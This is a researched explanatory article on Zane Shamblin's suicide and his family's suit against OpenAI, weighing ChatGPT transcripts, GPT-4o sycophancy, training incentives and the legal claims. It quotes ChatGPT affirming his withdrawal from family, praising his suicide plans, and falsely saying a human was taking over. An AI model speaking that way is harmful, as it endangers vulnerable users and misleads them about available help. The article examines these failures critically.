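# Zane Shamblin's suicide and his family's wrongful-death suit against OpenAI

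## What happened to Zane Shamblin, and what do his ChatGPT logs show?

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide in Texas in the early morning of July 25, 2025. He spent the last four and a half hours of his life exchanging messages with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On November 6, 2025, his parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from the people who loved him and then encouraged his suicide.

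The suit focuses on GPT-4o, a model (the system that generates ChatGPT's replies) that OpenAI released in May 2024. The parents object to its memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, and to its sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user when it should not. They also object that on Zane's last night, ChatGPT sent no crisis message (a reply referring a user at risk to a hotline or other human help) until he was minutes from death.

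The case drew attention partly because it was one of several filed together. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups representing the family, announced seven suits against OpenAI on the same day and accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". Reporters were already following the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, who had sued OpenAI that August. People were also worried about how many now confide in chatbots. PolitiFact paired Shamblin's story with a warning from psychotherapist Grace Berman that people were making emotional disclosures on a mass scale to systems not designed as clinicians. Unlike Raine, Shamblin was an adult, with two degrees. His family had his entire last conversation with ChatGPT and made it public.

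### What the public can read

Most of what outsiders know about the chats comes from two documents. The first is the complaint, the filing that opens a lawsuit and sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, which are not yet proved. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint*, which two other groups of lawyers also signed, includes the full last conversation, with every message timed to the second. It includes only passages the lawyers chose from the months before that night.

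The second is a CNN story, *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, in which Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reported on nearly 70 pages of messages from the final hours and on excerpts from thousands more pages. They do not say who chose the excerpts. As far as either document shows, the full log is not public, so nobody outside the case can count how often in 2025 ChatGPT pointed Shamblin towards other people and how often it pointed him away from them.

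The excerpts cannot stand in for the full logs, as one exchange shows. On July 4, 2025, ChatGPT offered to help Shamblin write a short text to relatives he had been ignoring. The complaint's narrative quotes the offer, then a reply that called his isolation a "lifeboat". It omits the reason ChatGPT gave for sending the text, which Kuznia and colleagues quote. ChatGPT told him that even if the text meant nothing to him, "*it might* to them." The omission is small, and the other replies from those weeks still look bad.

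The transcript also labels the replies only "assistant" and does not name a model. The family alleges that GPT-4o wrote them, and neither document points to a different model.

### From homework to confidant

Shamblin first used ChatGPT on October 3, 2023, for a computer science problem. That November, when he asked how it was going, it answered that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. He did not use it over Christmas. In late January 2024 he wrote that he struggled with overthinking and had been putting off finding a therapist, although his father had offered to help. ChatGPT encouraged him to go and suggested how he might explain what he was looking for.

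The family dates the change to late 2024. By then ChatGPT was replying in misspelt slang, and on December 27 it greeted Shamblin with "yo wassup melon man". He called it "byte". The Lanier Law Firm blames design changes, chiefly the memory feature, which OpenAI turned on by default. According to the complaint, the feature stored details about Shamblin to build intimacy.

The dates fit that account only loosely. ChatGPT's replies about therapy in January 2024 were already chatty and in lower case, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. ChatGPT may have copied some of its later style from Shamblin's own messages. Its declarations of attachment are harder to explain as imitation. In May 2025 ChatGPT told him it was proud of him, and in June it wrote that he mattered "to *me*" and that it was not going anywhere.

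That June message came in the conversation where, according to the lawyers, he first hinted at suicidal thoughts. On June 2 he wrote that he had thought of "the other way out" every day for perhaps two months. The conversation continued for almost four hours. In that time, ChatGPT twice mentioned the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text. Kuznia and colleagues found one of the mentions deep inside a long message affirming his right to be "pissed" and "tired".

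Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. ChatGPT approved of this in nearly all the replies that the complaint quotes from the following weeks. When he felt guilty on June 9 for not contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him he did not owe anyone his presence just because of a date on a calendar. On June 17 his father, who could see that his son's phone had not left the apartment for days, asked the police to check on him. Shamblin called his parents while the officers were there, which was the last time they heard his voice. The next morning, when he wrote that his parents had been texting, ChatGPT replied, "you don't owe them immediacy". On June 21 he didn't answer a call from his father, and ChatGPT called this a "power move". It also described his father's texts as an attempt to "control the narrative".

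These are the most damaging of the earlier excerpts. ChatGPT's only information about the parents came from what Shamblin typed while he was hiding something from them. The Lanier Law Firm says nothing in his chat history suggested trouble at home, yet ChatGPT referred in one reply to "the judgment, the eggshells" as though this were a known fact. Only the full log could confirm the firm's claim, but if it is right, ChatGPT introduced the idea of family conflict to a depressed user who had not described any.

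### The last conversation

Shamblin opened the chat at 11:36 pm on July 24 from his car, parked within sight of a lake. He asked whether ChatGPT remembered an earlier talk about looking into the abyss, then wrote that he was about to jump in and wanted company while he drank. ChatGPT answered that they did not have to climb out. Soon after midnight he mentioned the pages of goodbye notes he had written, and ChatGPT praised the writing. At 12:11 he wrote that his final words might be to a chatbot. ChatGPT replied that it would not try to drag him "back into the light", because "that ain't love".

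A few times, ChatGPT suggested that Shamblin could choose to live. At 12:07 it told him he didn't have to "walk offstage" just because things felt heavy. It was clearest at 1:33, when it wrote that he would not be weak for staying and spoke of giving it "one more sunrise". The same message said "i'm not here to stop you". He answered that he knew, but could not go on. ChatGPT replied that he deserved rest and that it loved him, rather than arguing or asking him to call someone.

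By then Shamblin had said he would act when his drinks ran out or the sun came up. From 1:38 ChatGPT filled the time with a "bingo card" of last things: a last meal, a last outfit, a final image of his life, and a line for people to remember him by. Shamblin enjoyed it, cried a little, and thanked ChatGPT for making the night fun.

At 2:06 he asked, "why am i stalling?" This was about as close as he came that night to voicing doubt, and a crisis counsellor would have pursued it. ChatGPT told him he was not stalling but "finishing the track with flair". Ten minutes later came the line that Kuznia and colleagues used as their title. Around 3:15 he recalled that a family cat had comforted him through a suicidal night in high school. ChatGPT first honoured the memory, but when he said he hoped to meet her again, it assured him that she was waiting.

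At 3:54 and again at 3:59, Shamblin said he was about finished, and both times ChatGPT said goodbye. ChatGPT sent its first crisis message of the night at 4:08:26, after more than four and a half hours, and it contained no phone number. The second, 22 seconds later, gave the 988 number. Three more followed without it, the last at 4:10:18. At 4:11, ChatGPT answered his last message, another goodbye, by praising him again, and ended by telling him he had done well.

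ChatGPT gave these different answers to nearly identical goodbyes. The messages sent at 3:59 and 4:11 match almost word for word, and ChatGPT answered both with praise. The five in between repeat the same text and add a line or two at the end, in one case only a thank-you, and ChatGPT answered each with a crisis message. Kuznia and colleagues describe the final message as copied and pasted. The transcript would look much the same if he had kept editing and resending a single message, and in that case ChatGPT may have written its last reply without the crisis messages in its context. Determining which happened would require OpenAI's records.

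In all five crisis messages, ChatGPT said that a human was taking over, "someone trained to support you through moments like this", but no human appears in the transcript. Shamblin had reason not to expect one. Three weeks earlier, in early July, he had written about giving himself permission not to exist, and ChatGPT had said it was handing him to a person. He tested this ("mic check") and asked whether it could really do that. ChatGPT answered, "nah, man – i can't do that myself", and explained that the message popped up automatically when a conversation got heavy.

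A chatbot's account of how it works is weak evidence, since it can make up an explanation. Here the events support the main point, because neither document records anyone stepping in, either in July or on the last night. A false promise of this sort may be worse than saying nothing, because it gives people who believe it a reason to wait instead of calling the hotline, and gives people who have already found it to be false a reason to ignore whatever comes with it, including the real phone number.

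### What else was happening in his life

Shamblin had been suicidal as a high school junior, and he told his parents in August 2023, two months before he first opened ChatGPT. In December 2024 he told a doctor that he was having a hard time and received a prescription for antidepressants, which the autopsy found in his system. The Lanier Law Firm states all of this in its complaint, while arguing that ChatGPT caused the decline that began in late 2024. Fortune (2025) summarised the seven suits as claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions "even when they had no prior mental health issues," which does not describe Shamblin.

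Being out of work also weighed on him. He told his parents that he was "pumping out" applications in a bad market for new graduates but, according to Kuznia and colleagues, he admitted in the note he left that he had never applied for a single job. He confided this to ChatGPT in the thread that began on May 31, along with his fear that his family would find out. According to the family's own complaint, he was avoiding their calls because of that fear. So he had a motive for withdrawing that did not come from the chatbot, though in the published excerpts the chatbot repeatedly told him that withdrawing was healthy.

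The transcript also shows that Shamblin wrote of being on "one chat site" from 11 am to 3 am, playing out stories with a character based on himself. Later messages make clear that he meant a different site from ChatGPT. This corrects the complaint's widely repeated claim, which Kuznia and colleagues also report, that he used AI apps from "11 am to 3 am" every day. He did use ChatGPT heavily, and mentioned thousands of messages there, but some of the immersion that the suit blames on OpenAI took place on another product.

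Shamblin had planned his suicide before that night. He wrote his notes before he opened the chat, and at 1:51 he said he had meant to die the evening before. It is therefore hard to argue that the last conversation gave him the idea. The conversation could still have helped him overcome doubts that might otherwise have stopped him. He may have had such doubts, since he had already put off his suicide once and spent more than four hours talking.

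### The lawyers' account against the transcript

The reporters and the lawyers agree on most of what happened but describe ChatGPT's role differently. Kuznia and colleagues report that ChatGPT "repeatedly encouraged" Shamblin as he discussed ending his life, mostly answering with affirmations but occasionally suggesting he could change his mind. In the complaint's narrative, the lawyers write that ChatGPT "goaded" him and leave out the 1:33 message, although the attached transcript includes it. The transcript easily supports "encouraged," but "goaded" implies pressure on someone who is holding back, and for most of the night ChatGPT followed Shamblin's lead, admired whatever he said and offered to keep talking.

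The complaint overinterprets one of Shamblin's messages. It alleges that he brought up his younger brother's graduation "in an effort to talk himself out of suicide", and that ChatGPT dismissed the reason. In the message, sent at 3:52, he says that he has just emailed his brother a computer passcode, that he will miss the graduation, and that he is proud of him. He does not offer the graduation as a reason to live. ChatGPT's reply, that missing it "ain't failure", is dreadful on either reading.

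Tech Justice Law writes on its web page about the case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, that ChatGPT gave Shamblin encouragement "and then detailed instructions up until the moment" of his death. The transcript contains no instructions, and Shamblin had the means and the plan before he began typing. The complaint repeats the charge in its legal claims but quotes no instructions from the earlier threads either. The phrase may have come from another case. Adam Raine's parents do allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods, and one paragraph of the Shamblin complaint counts Zane, who was 23, among "vulnerable minor users".

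Tech Justice Law also writes that ChatGPT kept "repeatedly asking if it was time yet". This claim has more support. ChatGPT asked this outright twice, at 2:03 and 3:21, both times while offering to keep talking. It also asked about his remaining drinks at 1:04, 1:43 and 1:57. He had tied his death to the last can at 1:23, so the two later questions came close to asking whether it was time. "Repeatedly" is fair if the questions about drinks count. The page does not mention ChatGPT's offers to keep talking, which were far more frequent than the questions.

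## Was GPT-4o unsafe in the ways the suit alleges?

The Shamblins' lawyers argue that ChatGPT wrote those replies because of how OpenAI trained, tested and instructed GPT-4o. This part of their complaint draws little on Zane's chats. Much of it, including some whole sentences, also appears in the *First Amended Complaint* that another firm, Edelson, filed for Adam Raine's parents. Evidence for or against the argument has to come mostly from OpenAI's own publications, reporters who spoke to its staff, and researchers who have studied the model.

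### Sycophancy

According to the complaint, OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter and agree with people so that they would keep talking. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its training, shows how a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

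User approval is the risky training signal because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone found an answer right or just pleasant to read. If a user complains about his family, an answer that takes his side will probably get more approval than one that asks how they see things. Over many ratings, the model learns to take the user's side, and it can do the same in conversations where agreement is dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving their answers. The Shamblins' lawyers also quote an experiment in which people who used sycophantic models became less willing to repair a quarrel, yet rated the answers more highly. The lawyers attribute the experiment to OpenAI without naming the study, and the attribution is unconfirmed.

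An update to GPT-4o that reached all users on April 25, 2025, made the model far too sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because trial users liked it. In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

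That update cannot itself explain what ChatGPT wrote in July, because OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and finished in about a day, five weeks before Shamblin's June 2 messages about suicide. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it for its gains in maths, science and coding, while telling the public that its behaviour was "more balanced". Nobody has published which version Shamblin was using in June and July. His ChatGPT had been talking like a friend since late 2024, before either update.

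It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wanted this behaviour. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 it was closely tracking how many users returned each day or week. Four employees told them that trial users of the April version were more likely to return daily, and this result outweighed the testers' doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a leaked January 2025 strategy paper that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition.

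All this is good evidence that OpenAI valued return visits enough to override a warning, but not that anyone set out to make GPT-4o agree with suicidal users. Sycophancy was also an industry-wide problem. When Anthropic, a rival developer, tested its own models and OpenAI's in 2025, it found some sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. This only partly helps OpenAI's case, because Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI launched the April update without one.

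### Memory and the humanlike manner

The memory feature adds saved details about a user to the model's input with each new message, without retraining the model on the user's chats. These details affect what the model writes next. If they include a nickname or a taste for slang, a new chat can open as if between old friends.

The rest of the model's manner comes from training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a team at OpenAI that changed ChatGPT's voice from a "prudent robot" to a warm, empathetic friend. The model also tends to continue the existing style of a conversation, including the user's. An affectionate reply from the model encourages the user to answer affectionately, which makes the model more likely to do so again.

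Real chats show some evidence of this loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations also ran longer after either side declared a romantic or friendly attachment. The second finding is only a correlation, since people who are already attached will both say so and keep talking.

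Shamblin's log has one passage where ChatGPT seems to draw on memory. When he asked on his last night about their talk of the abyss, ChatGPT replied that it remembered him being honest about how he'd been "ghostin", and about the guilt. He had written about both in June, so saved details are a plausible source. But a model can also invent a recollection to fit a prompt, and withdrawal and guilt would be easy guesses. Telling which happened would require the details ChatGPT had saved by that night and a record of what the model received. The lawyers do not trace any reply to a specific stored detail. They also wrongly define memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different phenomenon called memorization.

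OpenAI concedes that memory makes sycophancy worse "in some cases" and says it has no evidence of a broader effect. More importantly here, it later said, in August 2025, that it was still researching how to get ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. So ChatGPT could use a remembered nickname in a new conversation without reliably being more cautious. Shamblin's last conversation was a new chat, and he had sent his suicidal messages of June and early July in an older one. The lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI programmed the model to ignore accumulated signs of distress, but OpenAI's statements are evidence only of a weakness it had not solved.

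How much people use ChatGPT may also matter more than how humanlike it seems. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a humanlike voice made no difference to how participants fared, and that those who used ChatGPT most did worst on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

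### The week of safety testing

The lawyers allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They say he personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

The claim that testing took one week is well sourced. The Washington Post reported it in July 2024, in a story that the Sun Journal republished, and a member of OpenAI's testing team confirmed it. Another insider said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The story attributes the May launch date to OpenAI's leaders. It does not mention Altman overruling testers or months of planned evaluation.

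OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". He described weeks of rehearsal and a plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already checked, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

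The bigger difficulty for the family is that these tests covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so more time on them would have revealed little about how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal person. OpenAI looked at self-harm separately. Its system card for GPT-4o, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model, lists self-harm among the subjects on which testers tried to provoke bad answers.

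Two of the people the lawyers cite as witnesses to a rushed launch are also weak witnesses. William Saunders, who complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. The lawyers say the launch triggered the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but the Sun Journal reported that he had been absent since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, is a better witness. He resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

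Two former employees spoke anonymously to Kuznia and colleagues at CNN. One described an intense race in which the top AI companies were "all rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out". The other said that OpenAI had not prioritized mental health enough and that, on its current course, "a devastating effect on individuals and also children" was obvious. Neither is quoted discussing the tests of GPT-4o. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries on the record that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Years before GPT-4o, she had tried the company's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and sometimes received detailed, disturbing guidance.

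The lawyers have a stronger argument about how OpenAI tested the model. They infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, that OpenAI had scored GPT-4o on one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI's account of the April update partly supports the criticism. The company wrote that the safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to questions about suicide, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

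That gap lasted much longer than one week in 2024. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the launch and May 2025, so Shamblin was no longer using the model that the testers had hurried through. The rushed launch does little to explain replies written 14 months later, which are better explained by a continuing failure to test for sycophancy and emotional reliance.

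### From refusing to listening

OpenAI changed its written rules on suicide five days before it released GPT-4o. Its July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". According to Kuznia and colleagues, early versions answered such requests with "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new rules required the model to give users "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood".

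In February 2025 OpenAI also removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. It moved the subject to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations", where it instructed the model to try to prevent imminent harm. Requests for copyrighted material stayed on the list for automatic refusal, a contrast the family's lawyers emphasize.

The family's lawyers describe the 2024 wording as an order to keep suicidal users engaged, and say that the model was never to "change or quit the conversation". They leave out the end of the sentence about feeling heard, which Kuznia and colleagues quote. It told the model to "encourage them to seek support" and to provide crisis resources when applicable. Elsewhere the lawyers acknowledge that the February 2025 version mentioned such resources, but argue that the instruction to stay in the conversation overrode that guidance.

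Their account of the earlier rule is also doubtful, because they read the 2022 guidelines' ban on content that promotes self-harm as a ban on any discussion of it. OpenAI also says it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, ChatGPT had stopped simply refusing before Shamblin first used it in October 2023. But OpenAI published this account on the day the Raine family sued, so it had a strong reason to present its record well.

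The newer approach has a clinical rationale. Moore and colleagues, who included a psychiatrist, note that talking about suicidal thoughts can improve patients' clinical outcomes, and that acknowledging the feelings behind those thoughts can help. Someone who finally admits to such thoughts and meets a flat refusal to discuss them may not tell anyone else.

But the same researchers warn that indulging fantasies about suicide may not help and may make things worse. They add that these conversations have to suit each patient's circumstances, which chatbots may struggle to judge. A clinician who keeps a patient talking is also assessing the danger and can act on it. ChatGPT told Shamblin that a human was taking over, but nothing in the record shows that one did.

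The family wants a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about suicide or self-harm. That would have stopped the encouragement on Shamblin's last night. It would also cut off people the conversation was helping, just after they had disclosed something painful.

The change in wording cannot explain the worst replies. By the lawyers' own account, the new rules still included the instruction to "not encourage or enable self-harm", yet ChatGPT encouraged it for hours. The lawyers write that the Model Spec supplies the motivations behind every action ChatGPT takes, but OpenAI describes agreement with the Model Spec as only one of several signals in the rating it uses for training. The Model Spec also explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI still released the April update. OpenAI can still be criticized for telling a model to stay in conversations about suicide before it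 could rely on the model to follow the rest of the instructions.

The lawyers also allege, "on information and belief", that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after the 2024 change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress when the disturbing conversations of early 2025 took place. That makes it less likely that the company had such figures, though its failure to look also reflects poorly on it.

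### Long conversations

In its August 2025 post, a month after Shamblin's death, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when a user first expressed suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. This is probably because the model uses the earlier conversation to write each reply, so a long run of intimate messages can outweigh habits it learned mainly from short conversations.

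This fits Shamblin's chats only in part. In the long June thread, ChatGPT gave the hotline first and praised him for withdrawing later, but on the last night the crisis messages came at the end. OpenAI also said in the same post that its classifiers, the automated filters that flag dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, which may fit that night better.

Moore and colleagues have since confirmed 69 messages in the 19 users' logs that expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These logs are the closest comparison with Shamblin's because they record real conversations, mostly with GPT-4o as OpenAI deployed it. But 69 messages is a small sample, and the researchers recruited people who said chatbots had harmed them, so the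 percentages do not describe ordinary users.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) was a more controlled test. It gave different models the same 589 excerpts from 18 such users' conversations, most of them up to 20 messages long, and had another model judge each new reply. GPT-4o behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on two of the relevant measures. Replies linked to delusions rose from 32.3% to about 50%, and replies that built up a personal relationship also became more common. This supports the claim that GPT-4o was a step towards the confidant the family describes.

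GPT-4 Turbo, the older model, discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2% of its replies, compared with 25.0% of the original replies in the users' logs and 63.2% of replies from GPT-5.4, a much later model. These results do not support the idea that the older model was safe.

The researchers also tested the effect of conversation length, using GPT-5.4. When they added 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Longer histories also led to more relationship-building replies but no clear change in sycophancy. The test shows that the problem OpenAI admitted to is real and persists in a newer model, but it doesn't measure how bad the problem was in GPT-4o.

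GPT-4o was less sycophantic in the replay than the chatbots had been in the original conversations (35.5% of replies, compared with 62.2%). Much of that gap exists because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. But Moore and colleagues say part of it may come from features of the deployed product that their test left out, including memory across conversations. Their results may therefore understate the sycophancy some users encountered, and cannot show how much memory contributed in Shamblin's case.

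A perfect score on single prompts is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was unsafe in the ways the suit alleges. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), researchers ran long conversations designed to push models into unsafe replies, repeating them with 50 random seeds. A safe first answer did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. Unlike the researchers, Shamblin was not trying to break ChatGPT's rules, but a test that stops after one answer would have missed the later replies in both cases.

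## What must the family prove, and where does the case stand?

To win, the Shamblins must use evidence that OpenAI designed GPT-4o badly to support claims the law recognises, and they must show that the design caused their son's death. They sued in Los Angeles Superior Court (No. 25STCV32382), although CNN reported that they had filed in San Francisco. The defendants are Altman and three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent, the company that runs ChatGPT and the company that owns the technology. The Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm represent the family.

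The first two of those groups also brought the other six suits filed on November 6, 2025. The details below come from their petition to have one judge hear the cases, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

| Person | Age | Harm alleged | Who sued | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Suicide | Parents | Los Angeles |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Suicide | Father | San Francisco |
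| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 elsewhere in the petition) | Suicide | Parent | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Suicide | Wife | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Himself | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Herself | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Himself | Los Angeles |

The petition attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all seven. Shamblin's published chats show despair but no obvious delusion, so an expert who reads them may reject that label.

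### Is a chatbot a product?

Under California's strict liability rule, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. The rule doesn't cover services, whose providers are generally liable only if they were careless. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design decision like any manufacturer's.

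Older case law gives OpenAI some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, although two readers who relied on it became severely ill.

The closest ruling on a chatbot comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates the ruling on speech, because Conway only declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. A California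 judge doesn't have to follow it.

Under Conway's distinction between design and content, the memory feature and training on user approval look like design. A statement to Shamblin that he was ready to die looks more like content, and the family would have to show that the design led to it.

If ChatGPT is a product, the family can prove a design defect under either of two tests from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, they must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Few people expect a chatbot to praise a user's suicide plans for four hours. But courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI can argue that only experts can judge the safety of a language model.

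The other test weighs risks against benefits. The family must show that the design caused the harm, and OpenAI must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. Jurors can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Law professor Robin Feldman described a similar balance to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, when discussing another suit against OpenAI. The family has a good example of a feasible alternative in the transcript, because ChatGPT sent a hotline number at 4:08 am. OpenAI would have to explain why it couldn't have sent one at midnight.

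### Warnings, negligence and the remaining claims

To prove failure to warn, the family must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the risk. A related federal case, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, suggests how specific that knowledge must be. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and Courthouse News reported that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one.

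Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The Shamblins therefore need evidence specifically about self-harm. They have some, because OpenAI acknowledged in spring 2025 that a sycophantic update had reinforced users' negative emotions. Zane first wrote to ChatGPT about suicide after that, in June.

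The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. The Lanier Law Firm alleges that Shamblin would never have used or paid for ChatGPT if he had known the danger. That is plausible for October 2023, when he wanted help with homework. By July 2025 he was attached to it, and he kept using it after learning that it couldn't transfer him to a human as promised.

The negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI behaved as a reasonable company would. It could succeed even if ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The rushed launch and the missing sycophancy test matter most to this claim, because strict liability focuses on the product and not on how carefully its maker behaved.

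The family's unfair competition claim rests on a California law against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. To sue under it, a person must have lost money or property, which may be why the family mentions Zane's monthly subscription in the complaint. The law allows refunds and court orders but not damages for a death. The parents' wrongful death claim covers their own loss, and they also bring the claims Zane could have brought had he lived. To win on either, they must prove one of the underlying wrongs.

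To hold Altman personally liable, the Shamblins must also prove that he took part in the wrongdoing himself, and the public evidence about his role in the launch of GPT-4o is thin. Tech Justice Law thinks Conway's refusal to dismiss Character.AI's two founders matters for founders of other companies, but that dispute was about whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. The Shamblins don't face that difficulty because Altman lives in California.

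### Two criminal laws in a civil case

The family also relies on negligence per se, under which a court presumes a defendant was negligent if it broke a protective law. The presumption applies only if the harm is of the kind the law aims to prevent, and the defendant can rebut it with evidence. The suit is civil, so it cannot result in a criminal conviction.

All four families who sued that November over a death cite section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" guilty of a felony. ChatGPT encouraged Shamblin in any ordinary sense of the word. The obstacle is proving that the encouragement was deliberate, because courts don't attribute intentions to software, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI was reading the conversation.

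A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused harm autonomously. Even if the law applies to a death in 2025, it would only remove that defence, and the family would still need to prove intent.

California's courts have read section 401 narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record label after their 19-year-old son killed himself while listening to Osbourne's music. They lost, partly because the defendants had not intentionally helped any particular person to die. The Shamblins' case is stronger on that point, because ChatGPT was responding to one man who had told it his plan.

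Of the eight cases in the petition, only the Shamblins' also cites section 192(b), on involuntary manslaughter. Tech Justice Law calls them the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter. Section 192(b) avoids the problem of intent because it covers a death caused by a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection". But courts take that phrase to mean criminal negligence, a disregard for human life that goes well beyond ordinary carelessness. The family would therefore have to prove something worse than negligence to have a court presume negligence, and with that proof they would hardly need the presumption.

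A person can be convicted of manslaughter for encouraging someone's suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and told him to continue when he hesitated. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because its replies mostly followed Shamblin's lead, and it also raises the question of who, legally, was speaking.

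### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

The family must prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Shamblin's death, but not that it was the only cause. OpenAI will presumably point to his earlier suicidal period, his unemployment and the notes he wrote before opening the last chat. None of these rules out liability, because the law also protects people who are already vulnerable.

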